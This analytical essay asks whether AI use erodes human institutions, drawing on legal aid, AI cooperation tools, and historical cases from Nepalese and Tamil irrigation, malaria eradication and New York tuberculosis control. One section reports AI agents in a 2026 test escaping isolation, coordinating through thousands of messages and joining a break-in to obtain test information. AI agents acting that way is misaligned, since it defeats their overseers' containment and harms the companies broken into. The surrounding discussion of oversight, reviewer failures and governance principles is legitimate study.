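| 10 have a lawyer, 90 have no help | 35 |
| 10 have a lawyer, 90 use AI | 53 |
| The city closes its legal aid office and all 100 use AI | 50 |
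| All 100 have a lawyer | 80 |

AI does better than the current system, in which 35 tenants keep their homes, but worse than a well-run system, in which 80 would. At first, closing the legal aid office means that only three more tenants lose their homes. But the city also loses the lawyers who might have challenged an unfair eviction law, and a count of this year's cases would not include that loss.

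Perlman's comparison is right for a tenant who needs help today. Over a longer period, the city might have improved without AI, since a figure of 35 might have embarrassed officials into hiring more lawyers, while 53 might not. But the figure might also have stayed at 35 for decades, and then Perlman's comparison would be right in the long run too.

Horwitz also sees a difference in attitudes to risk. Perlman weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each use of AI. Hartzog and Silbey believe that the threat is catastrophic and irreversible, so Horwitz reads their argument as one for precaution.

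### Weak institutions that turn to AI

Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time". Horwitz goes further, calling AI an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. He argues that newspapers and universities had been losing authority over their own members for years. People's skills may have been declining too. The US National Center for Education Statistics found that the share of American adults with the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Most of that increase came too early for AI chatbots to have caused it.

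Weak institutions may lead to reliance on AI as well as result from it. A court with a three-year backlog has more reason to buy AI software than one that clears its cases in a month. It probably also has fewer people who could test the software or negotiate a good contract. If weak institutions are more likely to adopt AI, then AI use and institutional weakness will appear together even if the AI does no harm.

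Some models of decline leave this out by starting with healthy institutions. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a government whose human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with some safeguards. These timescales depend on equations that nobody has fitted to data from a real government.

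The starting point can determine the outcome, as it does in Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation. In the previous section's illustration, K was an institution's capacity, h was the share of the work people still did, and each year K moved a tenth of the way towards h. Suppose weaker institutions hand over more work, so that h = 1.5K − 0.4. At K = 0.8, people do 80% of the work and capacity doesn't change. With the same technology and the same rule, an institution that starts at 0.85 rises to about 0.93 after 20 years, but one that starts at 0.75 falls to about 0.67 and keeps falling.

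Scholars of oil states have also found that economies and institutions shape each other. Terry Lynn Karl made this point in 1997, in a passage quoted in a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*. If the same is true of AI, removing AI from a weak institution would not make it strong. Hartzog and Silbey agree that doing so won't necessarily fix anything.

### AI as an aid to cooperation

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks AI could help people cooperate where they now fail to. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools that developers might soon build with AI, including four that bear directly on collective-action problems.

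| Tool | How it would work | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | AI interviews between 3 and 300 people, summarises their positions and suggests next steps | Approve the proposal or object, until the group can accept it |
| Automated negotiation | Each party has an AI delegate, and the delegates bargain through a neutral system | Decide whether to accept the proposed deal |
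| Arbitration | Contracts send disputes to an AI adjudicator, which collects evidence and can release payments | Hear occasional appeals and audit a sample of cases |
| Confidential monitoring | An AI auditor reads one organisation's private data, reports to its partner on agreed questions, and deletes the data | Choose the questions and act on the report |

The case for these tools is strongest where an agreement doesn't exist yet because checking compliance would cost too much or reveal too many secrets. Suppose that two AI companies would both slow down if each could verify that the other had done so. They have no joint inspectorate that relying on AI could weaken, and a monitoring tool could make it possible to create one.

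Arbitration carries more risk because courts and human arbitrators already do this work. Forethought expects that people would rarely need to appeal to a human. But a judge who hears only a few appeals a year gets little practice with ordinary cases, and so is in a similar position to Bainbridge's plant operators. Facilitation requires more of people because group members still have to judge each proposal themselves.

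Even a neutral AI mediator would miss some good deals. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary procedure without outside money can find every deal that would benefit both. Each has a reason to misstate their valuation. If each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best procedure lets them trade only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does, which captures about 84% of the possible gains. The theorem assumes perfectly calculating parties who meet once, so real people may do somewhat better. Reputation and repeated dealings also help, and both depend on lasting institutions.

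The designers of these tools warn that people could use them for price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots. A price-fixing cartel also faces a collective-action problem, because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others. The members' distrust of each other protects customers. A confidential monitor that lets two rivals prove they have cut emissions could also let them prove that neither has cut its prices. The designers expect some versions to do more good than harm, but they are not yet sure which ones.

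### Keeping people in authority over AI agents

Institutions may also have to govern large groups of AI agents. Törnberg describes a case from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents took part in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. The company had meant to keep them isolated, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

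Törnberg concludes that making each agent safe is not enough, because the rules between agents also affect what they do. He offers seven principles, based partly on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities manage shared resources:

- Those who use a common resource should contribute to it.
- Decisions by those in authority should be open to appeal.
- Different bodies should do different jobs, such as producing work and judging it.
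- Judges should be independent of one another and, where possible, use different AI models.
- Institutions should reward criticism and correct their errors.
- People should set the purposes and the acceptable risks, while agents choose how to pursue them.
- Institutions should change their rules as evidence comes in.

For a scientific journal, the first principle could mean that anyone who submits papers by AI agents has to earn the right by providing good reviews. Törnberg has designed such a journal, MoltJournal, which applies five of the seven principles. He also proposes experiments that place matched groups of agents under different rules, because principles that work for people may not work for AI.

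The principle that people should set the purposes is the hardest to secure, because it requires people who can tell whether the agents are pursuing them. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who make the final decision but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Such politicians would be in the same position as a minister who can't tell a good bid from a bad one. Törnberg's proposed experiments could test for this by giving some agents a slightly wrong goal and recording whether the people in charge notice.

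### What differs from earlier technologies

AI can take over some of the oversight as well as the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect that reviewing an AI's decisions may require more AI. This could help, because an AI auditor can read far more files than a human can. But the reviewer may share the faults of the system it reviews. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of the errors get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared flaw, a little over 5% do.

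One AI system can also serve many institutions at once. Imagine 20 agencies with separate systems, each with a 2% chance of failing in any year. On average, one of them fails every two and a half years, and the other 19 can lend it staff. If all 20 use the same system, a failure comes only once in 50 years on average, but it affects every agency and none can help the others. Power grids and satellite navigation create similar risks, so AI differs from earlier technology partly in degree. But a power cut is obvious, whereas a shared error of judgement may go unnoticed, because agencies that compared their decisions would find that they agreed.

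Kulveit and colleagues also stress that AI, unlike earlier machines, may compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to others that the machines couldn't do. With AI, people could have no similar work to move to. If that is right, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to the long run, though it remains useful for institutions that still employ many people.

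### Disagreements that measurement could settle

Researchers could test several of the disputed claims, though most of the tests would take years.

| Disputed claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| States that need their citizens less serve them worse | Rights and public services in similar countries as the share of tax paid by workers changes |
| AI erodes expertise | Tests of staff working without AI, before adoption and several years after |
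| Weak institutions rely on AI more | Measurements of capacity from before each institution adopted AI |
| AI tools produce agreements that would not otherwise exist | Disputes assigned at random to an AI mediator, a human one or none |
| People keep real authority over AI | The share of deliberately planted errors that overseers catch |

Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. These would measure how much people rely on AI, but not what they could still do without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that by asking whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, and says independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures would help. An institution can check for all three now by withdrawing the AI for a day.

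Measurement would not settle how cautious to be. If a court system loses its expertise permanently, conclusive evidence of the loss would come too late to act on. Waiting for evidence may do little harm if the loss is reversible, while refusing AI leaves people without help they could have now. Evidence about how quickly institutions recover lost skills would narrow this disagreement, but people would still differ over how much present benefit to give up to avoid a small chance of permanent loss.

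## Irrigation communities in Nepal and South India

Farmers who share a canal face a collective-action problem every year, because each wants the water without the work of maintaining the canal. Many communities in Nepal and southern India had solved this problem long before engineers built concrete dams or farmers bought electric pumps. Their experience is the closest historical parallel to giving AI a task that people already manage together. These communities had working institutions when the new technology arrived, and researchers could return years later to see how those institutions had changed.

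### Why farmers near the intake need the others

The Argali Raj Kulo, a canal about 300 years old in the hills of southern Nepal, waters 48 hectares for about 155 households, according to the SES Library's *Argali Raj Kulo (Jethi Kulo) Irrigation System, Argali Village Panchayat, Southern Nepal*. Households earn their water by contributing labour or cash, and every year they rebuild the weir that diverts the stream into the canal. The SES Library's *Char Hazar (Charhajar) irrigation system, Damauli village, Tanahu district, Nepal* describes a canal with seven branches, where farmers have to repair a brush dam each year.

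Households near the intake get water first and could take nearly all of it. But they can't easily rebuild the dam alone, and households at the far end have no reason to help if no water reaches them. *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (Ostrom and Gardner, 1993) analyses how the two groups decide whether to work on the canal and how a bargain between them can benefit both.

A permanent dam can upset that bargain. In this invented example, 20 households farm near the intake and 20 at the far end, and the brush dam takes 200 days of work a year. Each household near the intake gets water worth 30 days' labour if they keep it all, and still 27 if they share, because extra water adds little to a wet field. Sharing gives each household at the far end water worth 12. Replacing the brush dam with permanent concrete headworks cuts the work to 20 days a year. The table shows the value of the water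 minus the work, in days of labour.

| Arrangement | Each household near the intake | Each household at the far end | All 40 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush dam, water and work shared | 22 | 7 | 580 |
| Brush dam, households near the intake keep the water and do the work | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Concrete headworks, water and work shared | 26.5 | 11.5 | 760 |
| Concrete headworks, households near the intake keep the water and do the work | 29 | 0 | 580 |

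Households near the intake gain by sharing water when the dam is made of brush, but with concrete headworks they gain by keeping it. The community then has 580 in total, the same as before the headworks, but households at the far end get nothing.

The households at the far end could pay for their share of the water. Each household near the intake now loses 2.5 days by sharing, and each one at the far end gains 11.5, so a payment worth 5 days would leave both better off. But somebody would have to measure the water, collect the payment and stop people from opening the gates at night. Under the old arrangement, households at the far end could enforce their share by refusing to help rebuild the dam.

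### Concrete headworks in Nepal

*An Institutional Analysis of the Effects of Different Modes of Assistance* (1998) reports that programmes with similar aims had widely varying results on Nepal's farmer-run canals, although policymakers and donors had long assumed that permanent dams and lined channels would bring large benefits. In *Improving the performance of small-scale irrigation systems*, Lam (1996) examined engineering and governance together and argued that permanent headworks can lower a canal's performance by weakening farmers' reasons to cooperate on maintenance. He also found that farmers on canals run by a government agency usually have little incentive to help manage them.

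Lam later compared more than 100 Nepalese systems. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) reports that the crude systems, built from mud, rock, timber and sticks, had significantly higher yields and more crops per year than those with concrete and iron headworks run by national agencies. Regmi's review of self-governance on Nepal's canals adds that the farmer-run systems in Lam's study also kept their canals in better condition and delivered water more effectively. Farmers on these systems trusted one another nearly twice as much as those on agency-run systems.

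The canals differed in management as well as construction, since farmers ran most of the crude ones and officials ran the concrete ones. Regmi describes officials with tiny budgets who set uniform rules and often neglected to enforce them, which would harm a canal whatever its dam was made of. Ostrom gives similar examples from forests and fisheries. When governments nationalised these resources, they took away the legal standing of local rules but lacked the staff to enforce their own, and overuse often followed. Those cases involved no new structures, so official control alone may explain much of the gap between Nepal's canals.

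The Chiregad project in Dang, in western Nepal, made both changes. With American aid, the irrigation department built permanent headworks and cement-lined canals in an area that five farmer-run systems already served. It also appointed a new users' committee that included none of the five systems' water managers. All five villages had received adequate water before the project, but only three received it consistently afterwards. According to Regmi, the new committee didn't function and the project also weakened an older farmers' association. The department could have built the same headworks and put the old managers on the committee, but nobody knows how that would have turned out.

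Regmi's own research in Chitwan, in the southern lowlands, comes closer to isolating the effect of need. Rivers running east to west there are gentle and flow all year, while those running north to south are steep, seasonal and prone to changing course. Farmers on the steep rivers have to repair their diversion dams more often. They had poorer harvests than farmers on the gentle ones, but followed their rules significantly better. This fits the idea that shared work helps keep an institution strong.

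### Aid that left the farmers in charge

A programme in the Indrawati valley, north-east of Kathmandu, improved canals without taking them away from the farmers. Nepal's Water and Energy Commission Secretariat began it in 1985 with money from the Ford Foundation. *From Design Principles to Principles of Design* (Ratajczyk, 2018) reports that officials first listed 119 farmer-run systems in the valley and picked out 23 that were at least two kilometres long and had enough water and room to expand. The farmers in each system then decided together whether to take part, which meant accepting new members, and those in 19 systems agreed.

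Each system had a fixed budget that could not cover every repair, so the farmers ranked the jobs. They put work that was essential for expansion and too hard to do unaided first, then improvements that would make the canal easier to run, and finally jobs they could manage themselves. If they worked efficiently, accepted lower wages or donated labour, they could spend the savings on jobs further down the list. They also had to elect a management committee, visit well-run canals to learn from other farmers, and write their own rules for operation and maintenance.

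Researchers recorded the state of the systems in about 1985, before the work, and again in 1991 and 1999. Wai Fung Lam and Elinor Ostrom (2010) analysed all three rounds in *Analyzing the Dynamic Complexity of Development Interventions*. The average irrigated area rose 42% in the first period of about six years, from 37.1 hectares to 52.6, and a further 12% in the next eight years, to 58.8.

The average hides a good deal of decline. Ratajczyk, using records from the same rounds, traced several measures for each system.

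| Measure | Systems that improved and kept the gain or added to it | Systems that improved, then declined | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigated area | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Physical condition | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Technical effectiveness | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| Short-run economic efficiency | 2 | 16 | 1 |

Most systems improved soon after the aid and then lost some of the improvement, as one would expect if maintenance didn't keep up with wear. Concrete and stone also age under good management, so a decline from a newly repaired state doesn't prove that cooperation weakened. The water supply at the far end of the canal is a better sign of whether farmers kept their bargain with each other. Ratajczyk counted seven systems where that supply improved, eight where it stayed the same and four where it worsened. So farmers near the intake don't generally seem to have used the better canals to cut off the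 others.

Lam and Ostrom used qualitative comparative analysis to find what the systems with lasting gains had in common. In this method, researchers record whether each case has certain features, then search for combinations that go with success. Lasting gains went with combinations of formal rules, fines for breaking them, steady leadership and continued collective work on the canal, and no single feature was enough. For example, a rule about cleaning days probably does little if nobody turns up and nobody collects the fine.

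That finding is plausible, but 19 cases give it only limited support. Four features that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, so there is little more than one system per combination on average. Good rules may also result from success, since a group with plenty of water has less to quarrel about. The programme had no control group, and it chose systems with room to grow whose members had already managed to agree on something. Some would probably have expanded without help. Ratajczyk also found that only 29 of the more than 500 items in the database had complete data for all 19 systems in all three rounds.

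Even so, farmers in the Indrawati valley received better structures and kept control, and most continued to share the water. This weakens the case that modern structures damage cooperation wherever they are built, as Lam's larger comparison could suggest. The programme also gave farmers practice in deciding, building and paying for things together, so the aid may have strengthened the institution while it repaired the canal. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of this came from the programme's design and how much from the farmers who joined.

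### Thirty years on

Ratajczyk visited 17 of the 19 systems in late 2016, because landslides and washed-out roads had cut off the other two. All but one of the 19 were still operating, and people blamed the one failure on Nepal's civil war. The farmers still coped with floods that damaged their canals nearly every year. They also adapted in ways no engineer had planned, and in one place they had built a whole canal to catch the water leaking from another. Elsewhere, the leaders replaced a stretch of earth and stone canal with plastic pipe. The pipe leaked less, but it caused a dispute because it ended an informal arrangement for sharing the leaked water.

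Two earthquakes in 2015 provided a rough withdrawal test, since they removed much of the physical system and left the farmers to restore it. Eighteen months later the canals were running at no more than 60% of their former productivity. The farmers lacked heavy equipment and materials, and in some places they had also lost leaders and knowledge. The slow recovery is weak evidence of atrophy, because villages with brush dams would also have struggled after such a disaster. But it shows that a well-run institution can handle familiar damage and still need outside help with far greater damage. The programme's farmer-to-farmer training network might have provided some of that help, but nobody had kept it going.

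*Achieving long-term success in irrigation commons* (Frey and Pokharel, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 218 Nepalese systems, which were surveyed again in 2013, 16 to 37 years after an earlier survey. In the second survey, 88% were still in use. The share with deteriorating canals had risen from 32% to 71%, but the share with enough water at the far end had also risen, from 40% to 69%. Service can evidently improve even as canals deteriorate, perhaps partly because farmers on some canals were drawing less water than before.

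Rules that farmers considered fair were the best predictor that an irrigation system would survive, followed by outside assistance and places where farmers could exchange information. A model that used only institutional features predicted survival better than models that also included the system's size. Outside assistance was also the best predictor of sound canals and headworks, which doesn't fit well with the view that outside help generally makes communities dependent. However, Frey and Pokharel make no claim about causes, and agencies may prefer to help groups that are already well organised. For many outcomes, even the best models did only a few percentage points better than always guessing the most common result.

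In the same decades there was a war, the form of government changed, and many men left to work elsewhere. Any of these could have damaged the canals even if technology played no part. Migration may have mattered less than expected. *Rural out-migration and water governance* reports a 2021 survey of 377 households in ten villages of far-western Nepal, where about 61% had had a migrant in the previous five years. Most migrants were men, but collective work on the canals hadn't fallen, because women did it instead.

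### Private wells and village tanks in Tamil Nadu

In the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, the shared system is usually a tank, a village reservoir behind a long earth bank. It catches monsoon rain from the slopes above and releases it through sluices to the fields below. Villagers traditionally cleared the feeder channels, dug out silt, strengthened the bank and appointed someone to distribute the water. This arrangement changed when private wells with motor pumps let farmers stop depending on the tank, whereas Nepal's concrete headworks improved the shared system itself.

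A well owner can water a crop when it needs water instead of waiting for a turn, and so has less reason to spend days digging silt out of the shared tank. Suppose 50 households maintain a tank with 200 days of work a year, or 4 days each, and none will give more than 6. If 10 of them get wells and stop contributing, the rest have to work 5 days each and the tank survives. If 20 stop, the rest would have to work nearly 7 days each, so they stop too. The wells that push the work past the 6-day limit therefore do far more damage than the earlier ones.

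Kei Kajisa, K. Palanisami and Takeshi Sakurai (2007) found in *Effects on Poverty and Equity of the Decline in Collective Tank Irrigation Management in Tamil Nadu, India* that collective management of the tanks declined as private wells spread. Farmers who had no well and depended on the tank alone lost the most, and the decline worsened poverty among them. Their position was much like that of the Karnataka villagers who lost social ties without borrowing from the new lender.

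Well owners can eventually lose too. Water seeping from a tank refills the wells below it, so neglecting the tank can leave them with less water. And when farmers pump from the same groundwater, each gains by pumping more while the water level falls for all. The wells solved the problem of sharing a tank for their owners but created a new collective-action problem underground, where it is much harder to see who is taking too much. This fits Weinberg's warning that a fix may replace one social problem with another.

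The area irrigated by tanks in Tamil Nadu fell 56%, from 936,000 hectares in 1960-61 to 410,000 in 2020-21. Tank irrigation varies with the monsoon, so a comparison of two single years can mislead, but rainfall alone is unlikely to explain a decline that large. It is harder to say how much of the decline the wells caused.

Free electricity may also explain the damage, either instead of the wells or together with them. Since about 1990 the state has charged farmers nothing for electricity to pump water, so a farmer with a well pays almost nothing for each extra hour of pumping. If power had been metered, farmers might have used the same wells to supplement the tanks in dry weeks, and more of them might have had a reason to maintain the tanks. In that case, the technology and the subsidy caused the damage together.

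Encroachment also reduces the area a tank can water, as people plant crops or build houses on the tank bed and across the feeder channels. But encroachment may itself be partly a result of the decline. A village that still needed its tank would have had a strong reason to stop the first house, but might have let it pass once its leading farmers all had wells. Population growth adds to the pressure on land, and as towns grow, some of the fields below the tanks are built over, a loss that village upkeep of the tank can't make up for.

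The institution was also under strain long before motor pumps. In 1858 the colonial government passed the Madras Compulsory Labour Act, partly to enforce the customary work that villagers owed on irrigation, which suggests that some were already not doing it. The state later took charge of the larger tanks, giving villagers another reason to leave repairs to others. The wells therefore probably sped up a decline that had already begun in some places, although that earlier decline doesn't explain why farmers without wells did worse where wells were common.

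In 2017 the state government revived the custom under its old name, *kudimaramath*, by funding farmers' associations to repair tanks and asking them to bear part of the cost. Like the Nepalese programme, it gave users some of the work. Public money can rebuild a bank within a season, but a farmer with a good well and free electricity still has little reason to clear the channels the year after. A fair test of whether the revival restored the institution as well as the tanks would be to count how many farmers turn up for maintenance a few years after the grants stop.

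### Which losses mattered

These technologies solved the problem for some farmers but not for others. Concrete headworks stop the dam from washing away, but at Chiregad two of the five villages no longer got reliable water. Wells gave their owners better irrigation than most tanks ever had, but made things worse for neighbours without one. An official who judged the wells by the state's total harvest could have called them a success without noticing the harm to those neighbours.

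Farmers' capacity to manage irrigation together grew in some places and declined in others. The Indrawati farmers had to choose repairs, elect a committee and write rules, and years later most of their systems shared water at least as well as before. At Chiregad the new committee displaced people who knew how to run the canals. In Tamil Nadu fewer farmers needed the tank managers as wells spread, though nobody dismissed them. Decline from disuse is probably the hardest kind to prevent, because each farmer who buys a pump is making a sensible choice and no official decides to close the institution.

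Losing the ability to build brush dams may not matter much if the concrete lasts and somebody can repair it. Farmers still need to be able to agree on who gets water, who works and who pays, whatever kind of dam they have. Tamil Nadu's villages need the same abilities even if they never use their tanks again, because they now have to limit pumping from shared groundwater. Villages that kept up their tank meetings could at least use them to start discussing those limits.

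## Malaria, tuberculosis and smallpox campaigns

Controlling an infectious disease is a collective-action problem because someone who drains a breeding pool or finishes a course of pills also protects neighbours who do nothing. Public health services exist partly for that reason. In the mid-twentieth century they gained three powerful technologies: the insecticide DDT against malaria, antibiotics against tuberculosis (TB), and a freeze-dried vaccine against smallpox. Smallpox disappeared, but malaria came back in many countries that had suppressed it, and TB came back in New York City.

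### Local knowledge and DDT

Only some mosquito species carry malaria, and each breeds in its own kind of place. Before 1945, specialists called malariologists worked out which species carried the disease locally and then made the landscape less suitable for it. *Malaria control by commodities without practical malariology* (Baird, 2017) gives examples from Malaya and Java. One Malayan carrier needed shade, so Malcolm Watson stopped it from spreading malaria by removing shade trees. At a site in West Java, repeated flushing of the rice paddies cut the share of residents with enlarged spleens, which chronic malaria causes, from more than 85% to below 5%. Across 16 projects that changed the environment, most of them before 1945, malaria fell by an average of 88%.

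DDT seemed to make this local study unnecessary. When sprayed on house walls, it killed resting mosquitoes for six months or more, while earlier sprays had to be applied weekly. In 1955 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), approved a programme to eradicate malaria worldwide. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes the plan as four or five years of spraying, followed by three years of finding the last cases. Mosquitoes in Greece had shown resistance to DDT by 1951, and the programme's supporters wanted to finish before DDT stopped working elsewhere.

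WHO's expert committee assumed that it had all the knowledge it needed. It told countries to set up spraying organisations separate from their ordinary health services, and only countries that followed its methods could get international money. Campaign managers gave up draining marshes and preventing bites, and at first they thought even antimalarial drugs were unnecessary. They saw experienced malariologists as a hindrance because they kept adapting the plan to local conditions. The managers preferred to hire young staff from WHO's new training centres. The new committee for the canals at Chiregad later left out the old water managers in a similar way.

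The programme helped eliminate malaria permanently from many regions, although Nájera and colleagues note that most of the reduction came in areas that already had well-run control programmes. Countries that WHO later registered as free of malaria had generally spent years building rural health services and teams that could track the disease. DDT therefore seems to have worked best where an institution was ready to use it. But those countries also had less malaria to begin with, so their institutions may explain only part of their success.

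*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith et al., 2012) reports that spraying helped to reduce Sri Lanka's malaria from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963. The authorities then stopped spraying, as WHO's plan advised, and by 1969 there were 538,000 cases. The country still knew how to spray, but it had become bad at detecting when it needed to. Its surveillance system had failed to react to four years of worsening figures, and nobody had used 30 years of local knowledge about when epidemics tended to return.

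WHO's rules made this kind of failure more likely. The expert committee had wanted the decision to stop spraying an area to be based on local judgement. Managers found that too vague and asked for exact figures, so the committee supplied some, such as fewer than 0.5 cases per 1,000 people a year. Managers then stopped spraying automatically once an area met the figures, whether or not the local health service could detect a new outbreak.

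In 1969 the Assembly accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria soon and would have to go back to controlling it. By then much of the necessary expertise had gone. Years of routine spraying had given professionals little reason to stay, so programmes lost the people who could work out where to spray. They kept the sprayers, because unions made it hard to dismiss them. Fewer scientists had trained in malaria, too, because the disease seemed about to vanish. Research picked up again only when drug-resistant malaria spread in South-East Asia and the US army needed new medicines for the Vietnam war.

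Baird blames much of this on DDT and its successors. He argues that they made the old expertise seem redundant, and that eventually hardly anyone had it. He is campaigning to revive that expertise, and he admits that the early malariologists may have published their successes more often than their failures. The Second World War had also interrupted their work before DDT became widely available. Their methods needed a specialist at each site, so many of the villages that DDT reached would probably have had no malaria control without it.

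WHO could also have used DDT without pushing the experts aside, by keeping them to choose targets and watch for trouble. China partly ignored WHO's instructions and eliminated malaria from most of its territory by relying on health workers rooted in local communes to find cases and calling in larger control measures when needed. Some of the old knowledge survived without the experts because Javanese farmers made flushing their paddies a permanent practice. The mosquito it targeted still exists there, but in numbers too small to matter.

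### Seventy-five resurgences

Cohen and colleagues searched the medical literature for places where malaria had risen for more than one season after control efforts had reduced it. They found 75 such resurgences in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Two reviewers recorded every cause suggested for each resurgence, whatever the quality of the evidence, so one resurgence could have several listed causes. They sorted these causes into categories.

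| Suggested cause | Resurgences, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Weakened control programme | 68 (91%) |
| – lack of funds | 37 |
| – complacency or poor execution | 32 |
| – war or disaster | 17 |
| – deliberate end to control | 17 |
| Conditions more favourable to malaria, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 (59%) |
| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 (32%) |

The 91% is based on opinions about what caused each resurgence. The first row includes every resurgence that at least one report attributed to the programme, even in passing. Of the 273 suggested causes, only 45 came with any detailed analysis, and 27 of those 45 concerned weakened programmes. Cohen and colleagues point out that people who worked for a national programme may have been less likely to blame it. Programme failure seems to have been common, but the true share could be well above or below 91%.

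Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that DDT caused programmes to weaken. Spraying holds malaria below the level that the local climate, mosquitoes and living conditions would support, so malaria tends to return when spraying stops for any reason. Several programmes weakened for reasons other than carelessness caused by DDT. In Ethiopia, foreign funding ended after a military regime took power. In Zanzibar, the president suspended spraying because he believed that Africans were "malaria-proof". Some African pilot projects simply reached their planned end.

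In other cases success does seem to have led to the cuts, which is the funding mechanism of atrophy. Donors phased out their help to Thailand in 1970, the year after the share of blood tests showing malaria fell to 1.7%. Within six years the share had risen to 8%. Swaziland's programme shrank from 36 staff to seven once malaria no longer seemed a public health problem, and epidemics followed. But a successful drainage programme might have lost its funding in the same way. In 1927, more than a decade before anyone used DDT against malaria, a League of Nations commission quoted by Nájera and colleagues complained that most antimalarial campaigns had begun with inflated hopes and ended with people giving up in disappointment.

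The review also includes only places where malaria came back. Measuring the danger of weakening a programme would require counting the weakened programmes that had no resurgence as well. Cohen and colleagues offer a partial check, using an earlier list of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, mostly during the WHO campaign. Only four later had a resurgence. Taiwan had none, although its conditions favoured malaria and it had depended on foreign money. Resurgence is probably easier to prevent after elimination, because cases have to arrive from abroad before they can spread, but the list also shows that reliance on DDT didn't always end in decline.

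### Tuberculosis in New York

Tuberculosis was declining in New York long before a cure existed. The New York City Health Department's *New York City Annual Tuberculosis (TB) Summary 2025* (2026) includes records going back to 1900.

| Year | TB cases | TB deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 32,065 | 211.3 |
| 1940 | 9,005 (lungs only) | 49.4 |
| 1960 | 4,699 | 10.6 |
| 1980 | 1,514 | 2.0 |
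| 1990 | 3,506 | 3.5 |
| 2000 | 1,311 | 0.5 |
| 2020 | 444 | 0.3 |
| 2025 | 743 | not yet available |

The death rate from tuberculosis fell by about three-quarters between 1910 and 1940. Antibiotics arrived later in the 1940s and pushed it down much further. Patients who had once spent months in hospital could now take pills at home, but they had to keep taking them for months after they felt better. If they stopped early, the disease could return in a form that resisted the drugs, so the health service now had to keep track of them.

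Funding for this work fell as cases declined. *The U-shaped Curve of Concern* (Reichman, 1991) describes how a programme succeeds, concern fades, governments cut the budget, and the disease returns. The federal government gave more than $20 million in TB grants in 1969 and phased them out between 1970 and 1972, leaving states to decide whether to spend general health grants on TB. New York's annual spending on the disease fell from $40 million in the years to 1973 to about $24 million in 1978. In 1979 the state ended a contract that had paid for half of the city's programme. A smaller budget wasn't unreasonable in itself, since cases fell by 42% between 1970 and 1980. *The Impact of Economic Crises on Communicable Disease Transmission and Control* reports that budget cuts also closed district health centres in the city, and that follow-up treatment and screening suffered.

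*Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City* (Brudney and Dobkin, 1991) followed 224 consecutive TB patients admitted to a large public hospital in the first nine months of 1988. The hospital discharged 178 of them on treatment and lost track of 159 of those (89%) before they finished it. Within a year, 48 patients were back with active TB. The hospital discharged 40 of these on treatment again and lost track of at least 35. The drugs worked for people who took them properly, but hardly anyone was making sure that these patients took them.

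That hospital was an extreme case. Hayward and Coker (2000) report in *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* that 40% of patients across the whole city didn't complete treatment in 1989. By the early 1990s, 19% of patients with laboratory-confirmed TB had a strain that resisted several drugs. Incomplete and badly chosen treatment helped to create such strains, but resistant cases rose suddenly mainly because the strains spread among hospital patients with HIV, at a time when hospitals took too few precautions against airborne infection. TB cases peaked at 3,811 in 1992, according to *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries*.

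The city recovered by rebuilding its follow-up system. Health workers began watching patients take their pills, a method called directly observed therapy. Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues (1995) report in *Tuberculosis in New York City* that between 1992 and 1994 the number of patients in this programme rose from fewer than 100 to nearly 1,300, and the city's TB cases fell by 21%. The city also paid some patients to stay in treatment and built isolation rooms in its hospitals. By 1995 the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion. Savings of $16 million a year on TB from 1974 to 1992 would have totalled about $300 million, though cuts to the programme did not cause all of the epidemic's cost.

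### HIV, homelessness and the fiscal crisis

In *Rebuilding the Public Health Infrastructure*, Hamburg (1993) blamed the epidemic on poverty, homelessness and AIDS. All three clearly mattered. HIV weakens the defences that keep a dormant TB infection in check, and about half of the patients in the 1988 study had HIV or a related illness. About 68% were homeless or had unstable housing, which makes it hard to keep appointments, and TB spreads easily in crowded shelters.

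Brudney and Dobkin found, however, that patients without AIDS or a related illness were more likely to abandon treatment than those who had it, so HIV doesn't explain why the hospital lost track of so many patients. When the city rebuilt its programme, cases fell by more than 20% among both people with HIV and homeless people, before effective drug combinations for HIV became available in 1996. *Latent Tuberculosis and Active Tuberculosis Disease Rates among the Homeless* (McAdam, Bucher and colleagues, 2009) reports that TB in a group of large shelters fell from 1,502 cases per 100,000 people in 1992 to none in 2006. The city still had homeless people, but TB was no longer spreading among them in the same way.

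London's TB rates rose between 1988 and the late 1990s much as New York's had in the first ten years of its epidemic, although London patients were less likely to have HIV. London's TB services were also underfunded and split among many hospitals. But the two epidemics weren't quite the same, because a larger share of London's patients were immigrants, some of whom had probably caught the infection abroad.

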